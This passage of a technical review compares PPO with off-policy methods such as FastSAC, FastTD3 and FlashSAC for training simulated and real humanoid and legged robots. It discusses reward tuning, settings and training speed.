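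They also tested whether rewards tuned for one algorithm suit another, using a simulated G1:

| Reward tuned for | Result with PPO | Result with FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Natural walk | Abrupt arm movements, unfit for a real robot |
| FastTD3 | Slow training, and a walk that is too slow | Smooth walk |

This is direct evidence, though from a single robot, that a reward can be fitted to an algorithm. Another algorithm may therefore do badly on a reward tuned for PPO only because of the reward's weights. A high return does not show that the reward suits the algorithm either, because FastTD3 learned the PPO-tuned reward quickly, but the robot's arms still moved abruptly.

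The first version of FastSAC, which applied the same ideas to SAC, was unstable. In December 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues at Amazon reported a stable version that controlled all of a humanoid's joints, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. Both FastSAC and FastTD3 trained simulated humanoids to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes on one GPU. PPO was much slower and performed poorly when the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds. Policies trained with FastSAC also ran on a real G1, including a dance of more than two minutes.

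However, the team had to change several of its own recommendations within seven months:

| Setting | May 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the two critics | The lower estimate is usually better | The average is better |
| Layer normalisation | No significant gain | Stabilises difficult tasks |
| Largest exploration noise in FastTD3 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Weight decay, which keeps weights small | 0.1 | 0.001 |

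The later tasks involved more joints, so the earlier advice may have been right for the earlier tasks. But users could not simply reuse the settings on a more complex robot. Even in the December version, walking and imitating recorded movements needed different discount factors and entropy targets. FastSAC and FastTD3 were faster than PPO, but these papers do not show that either method needs less tuning.

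### FlashSAC

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, tried to combine speed with a single group of settings. They tested their version of SAC on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. On the fast simulators, it runs 1,024 robots in parallel and makes 2 gradient steps for every 1,024 new transitions, with 2,048 transitions in each batch. The average number of uses per transition is

$$\frac{2 \times 2{,}048}{1{,}024} = 4$$

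PPO usually makes five passes over its data, so it uses each transition five times. FlashSAC uses each transition no more often than that, but spreads the uses over a longer period. Its buffer holds up to 10 million transitions, or about 9,800 steps from each robot, and each batch mixes data from many past policies.

Kim and colleagues argue that this variety matters most for complex robots. For a task in which a robot hand turns a cube, they compared a million transitions from the buffer with a million from the final policy. The buffer covered a much wider range of finger movements and cube positions. PPO also collects varied data over a training run, but at any moment it learns only from data collected by its latest policy.

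FlashSAC's networks have 2.5 million weights, at least five times as many as usual for off-policy methods. Large critics can amplify their own errors because their targets depend on their own predictions. To limit this, FlashSAC rescales every weight vector to length 1 after each gradient step, normalises the signals inside the network and scales the rewards. For exploration, it sometimes repeats the same random noise for up to 16 steps, which produces longer movements than fresh noise at every step.

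FlashSAC did slightly better than PPO on 15 tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, and it reached clearly higher returns in much less time on 10 tasks with humanoids and robot hands. Kim and colleagues show these margins as learning curves and do not summarize them in a single number. PPO trained on 200 million steps per task and FlashSAC on 50 million, so PPO used about three times as much computation.

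They also trained policies for a real G1 with 29 joints:

| Task | FlashSAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | About 20 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Climbing stairs 15 cm high | About 4 hours | Nearly 20 hours |

These times reflect both the algorithm and the reward. Kim and colleagues describe the reward coefficients as identical in the main text but list different ones in the appendix. For example, the penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's commands is 50 times as large for FlashSAC as for PPO. PPO loses 200 points for a fall, whereas FlashSAC earns a small bonus for each step without one. The appendix explains that the two algorithms need different weights to work on the real robot. That agrees with the FastTD3 experiment, but it means the table compares two algorithms that each have their own tuned reward.

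In the simulated tests, PPO had the advantage of settings tuned for individual tasks, while FlashSAC used one configuration for all 25 tasks on the fast simulators, apart from a discount factor that followed each simulator's default. FlashSAC's final results were also similar across a wide range of entropy targets, corresponding to target action spreads from 0.05 to 0.25. This is some of the best evidence that an off-policy method can work on many robots without retuning. However, Kim and colleagues studied its settings on four of the benchmark tasks, so they chose the configuration with some knowledge of how it performed on the benchmark.

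The first author and one of the two corresponding authors work at Holiday Robotics, which hosts the project's web page. Other authors work at the companies KRAFTON and Turing. Several of them had also developed earlier off-policy methods. A comparison by researchers with no stake in either approach would be more convincing, though this is no reason to dismiss the results.

FlashSAC's results also suggest that SAC need not be slower than PPO. Its developers attribute its speed partly to infrequent updates, but Sabatini and colleagues updated even less often, with one gradient step per 983 new transitions compared with FlashSAC's one per 512. FlashSAC more likely owes its speed to needing far fewer transitions to learn, perhaps because its networks are larger and more stable.

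### A task on which PPO got stuck

*PPO vs. SAC*, the study of a two-armed space robot, gives an example of PPO converging on a poor solution. In a two-dimensional simulation, each arm had to move its gripper to a target at the right angle. SAC succeeded in 78.6% of episodes and PPO in 7.4%. PPO usually learned to keep the grippers a few centimetres from the targets, where the robot collected a small reward at every step.

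PPO failed the task but had a higher average undiscounted return than SAC, 1,424 compared with 347. Its episodes typically lasted 569 steps, so it earned about 2.5 points per step. With PPO's discount factor of 0.99, hovering indefinitely has a discounted return of about $2.5/(1-0.99) = 250$ points, close to the 300-point bonus for finishing. With a discount factor of 0.97, that return is only about 83 points.

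The researchers therefore retrained PPO with a discount factor of 0.97, but its success rate fell from 10% to 4% on the same seed. Removing the reward for hovering lowered PPO's success rate to 0% and SAC's to 54%. Longer training did not solve the problem either. One PPO run levelled off at 15% to 22% after 16 million steps, and another configuration reached only 1% after 50 million.

They suggest that PPO rarely succeeded and soon discarded the data when it did, whereas SAC could replay each success many times. That is plausible, but each of these extra checks used only one seed, and none included PPO's entropy bonus, which directly affects exploration. The main comparison used five seeds and a simulated robot with only eight joints. The results show that PPO can remain stuck despite several reasonable changes, but not how often this happens on other robots.

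### Counting the settings that users change

Published settings offer another way to compare how much tuning the algorithms need. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, list the defaults for their robot training system and the changes they made for each task. The system can use two physics simulators, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim. This table counts the changed settings, leaving out the length of training and how often the program saves its progress:

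| Task | Simulator | PPO | SAC | FlashSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 imitating recorded movements | Both | 2 | 8 | – |
| G1 walking on flat ground | MuJoCoUni | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| G1 walking on flat ground | MotrixSim | 6 | 3 | – |
| Four-legged Go2 walking on flat ground | MuJoCoUni | 5 | – | 3 |

If we include the settings for training length and saving, imitation requires 4 changes for PPO and 10 for SAC. PPO looks much easier on that task, but SAC requires fewer changes than PPO for G1 walking in the other simulator. The FlashSAC column shows that this team changed several settings even for simple walking, whereas FlashSAC's developers used one configuration.

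The counts are only a rough guide, because a changed setting does not prove that the default would have failed, and a large change counts the same as a small one. PPO's defaults have also had more years of use. Its clipping range of 0.2, λ of 0.95, discount factor of 0.99, five passes and four minibatches match the settings that Rudin and colleagues published in 2021.

Those five PPO settings stayed the same on all 16 tasks, which included walking, acrobatics and turning objects in a robot hand. The changes between tasks were mostly to the number of robots, the starting learning rate, input normalisation and the amount of exploration. This is good evidence that PPO's core settings transfer between robots. When Jia and colleagues went from walking to imitation with SAC, they changed the discount factor and how fast the target critics update. But they published SAC or FlashSAC settings for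 only five tasks, so a full comparison is not possible.

### What robotics developers use now

PPO is still the usual choice. In December 2025, Seo and colleagues called it the de facto standard for training policies in simulation and running them on real robots. They noted that widely used libraries, including Isaac Gym, MuJoCo Playground and RSL-RL, often supported only PPO. Many users therefore never chose between PPO and SAC. In 2026, Jia and colleagues still described PPO as the practical default for many large training jobs. DexWeave and TopoRetarget, two 2026 projects on humanoids and robot hands, also use PPO.

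Off-policy alternatives to PPO are becoming easier to try. Amazon's public Holosoma code includes FastSAC and FastTD3, and Sabatini and colleagues released their SAC as an extension of RSL-RL. UniLab offers PPO, FastSAC and FlashSAC in one system. Researchers are also still developing methods for humanoids that use an entropy bonus, such as *FastDSAC* (2026).

Off-policy methods can also make better use of a computer's separate processors. UniLab simulates robots on the CPU while the GPU trains the networks. SAC can learn from its buffer while new data arrive, but ordinary PPO has to wait for each batch. Training a G1 to walk with FastSAC took Jia and colleagues 3.0 minutes, down from 18.3 on the same GPU and CPU. With ordinary PPO, UniLab was about as fast as a system that ran everything on the GPU.

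PPO remains a sensible choice for training a four-legged robot or a simple gripper when the simulator is fast and the reward already works with PPO. Training takes minutes, the settings are well tested, and the best off-policy methods improve the final result only slightly. Changing algorithms could also mean tuning the reward again.

FastSAC or FlashSAC is now worth trying first for a humanoid or a many-fingered hand, particularly if each training run takes hours. Either is also worth trying first when simulation is slow. Kim and colleagues found that FlashSAC did far better than PPO on 40 tasks with only one simulated robot at a time, even though PPO had four times as many steps.

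The case for SAC is strongest when a robot must keep learning after training in simulation. Sabatini and colleagues designed their version for this use, but they tested it only in simulation and left training on the physical robot for future work.
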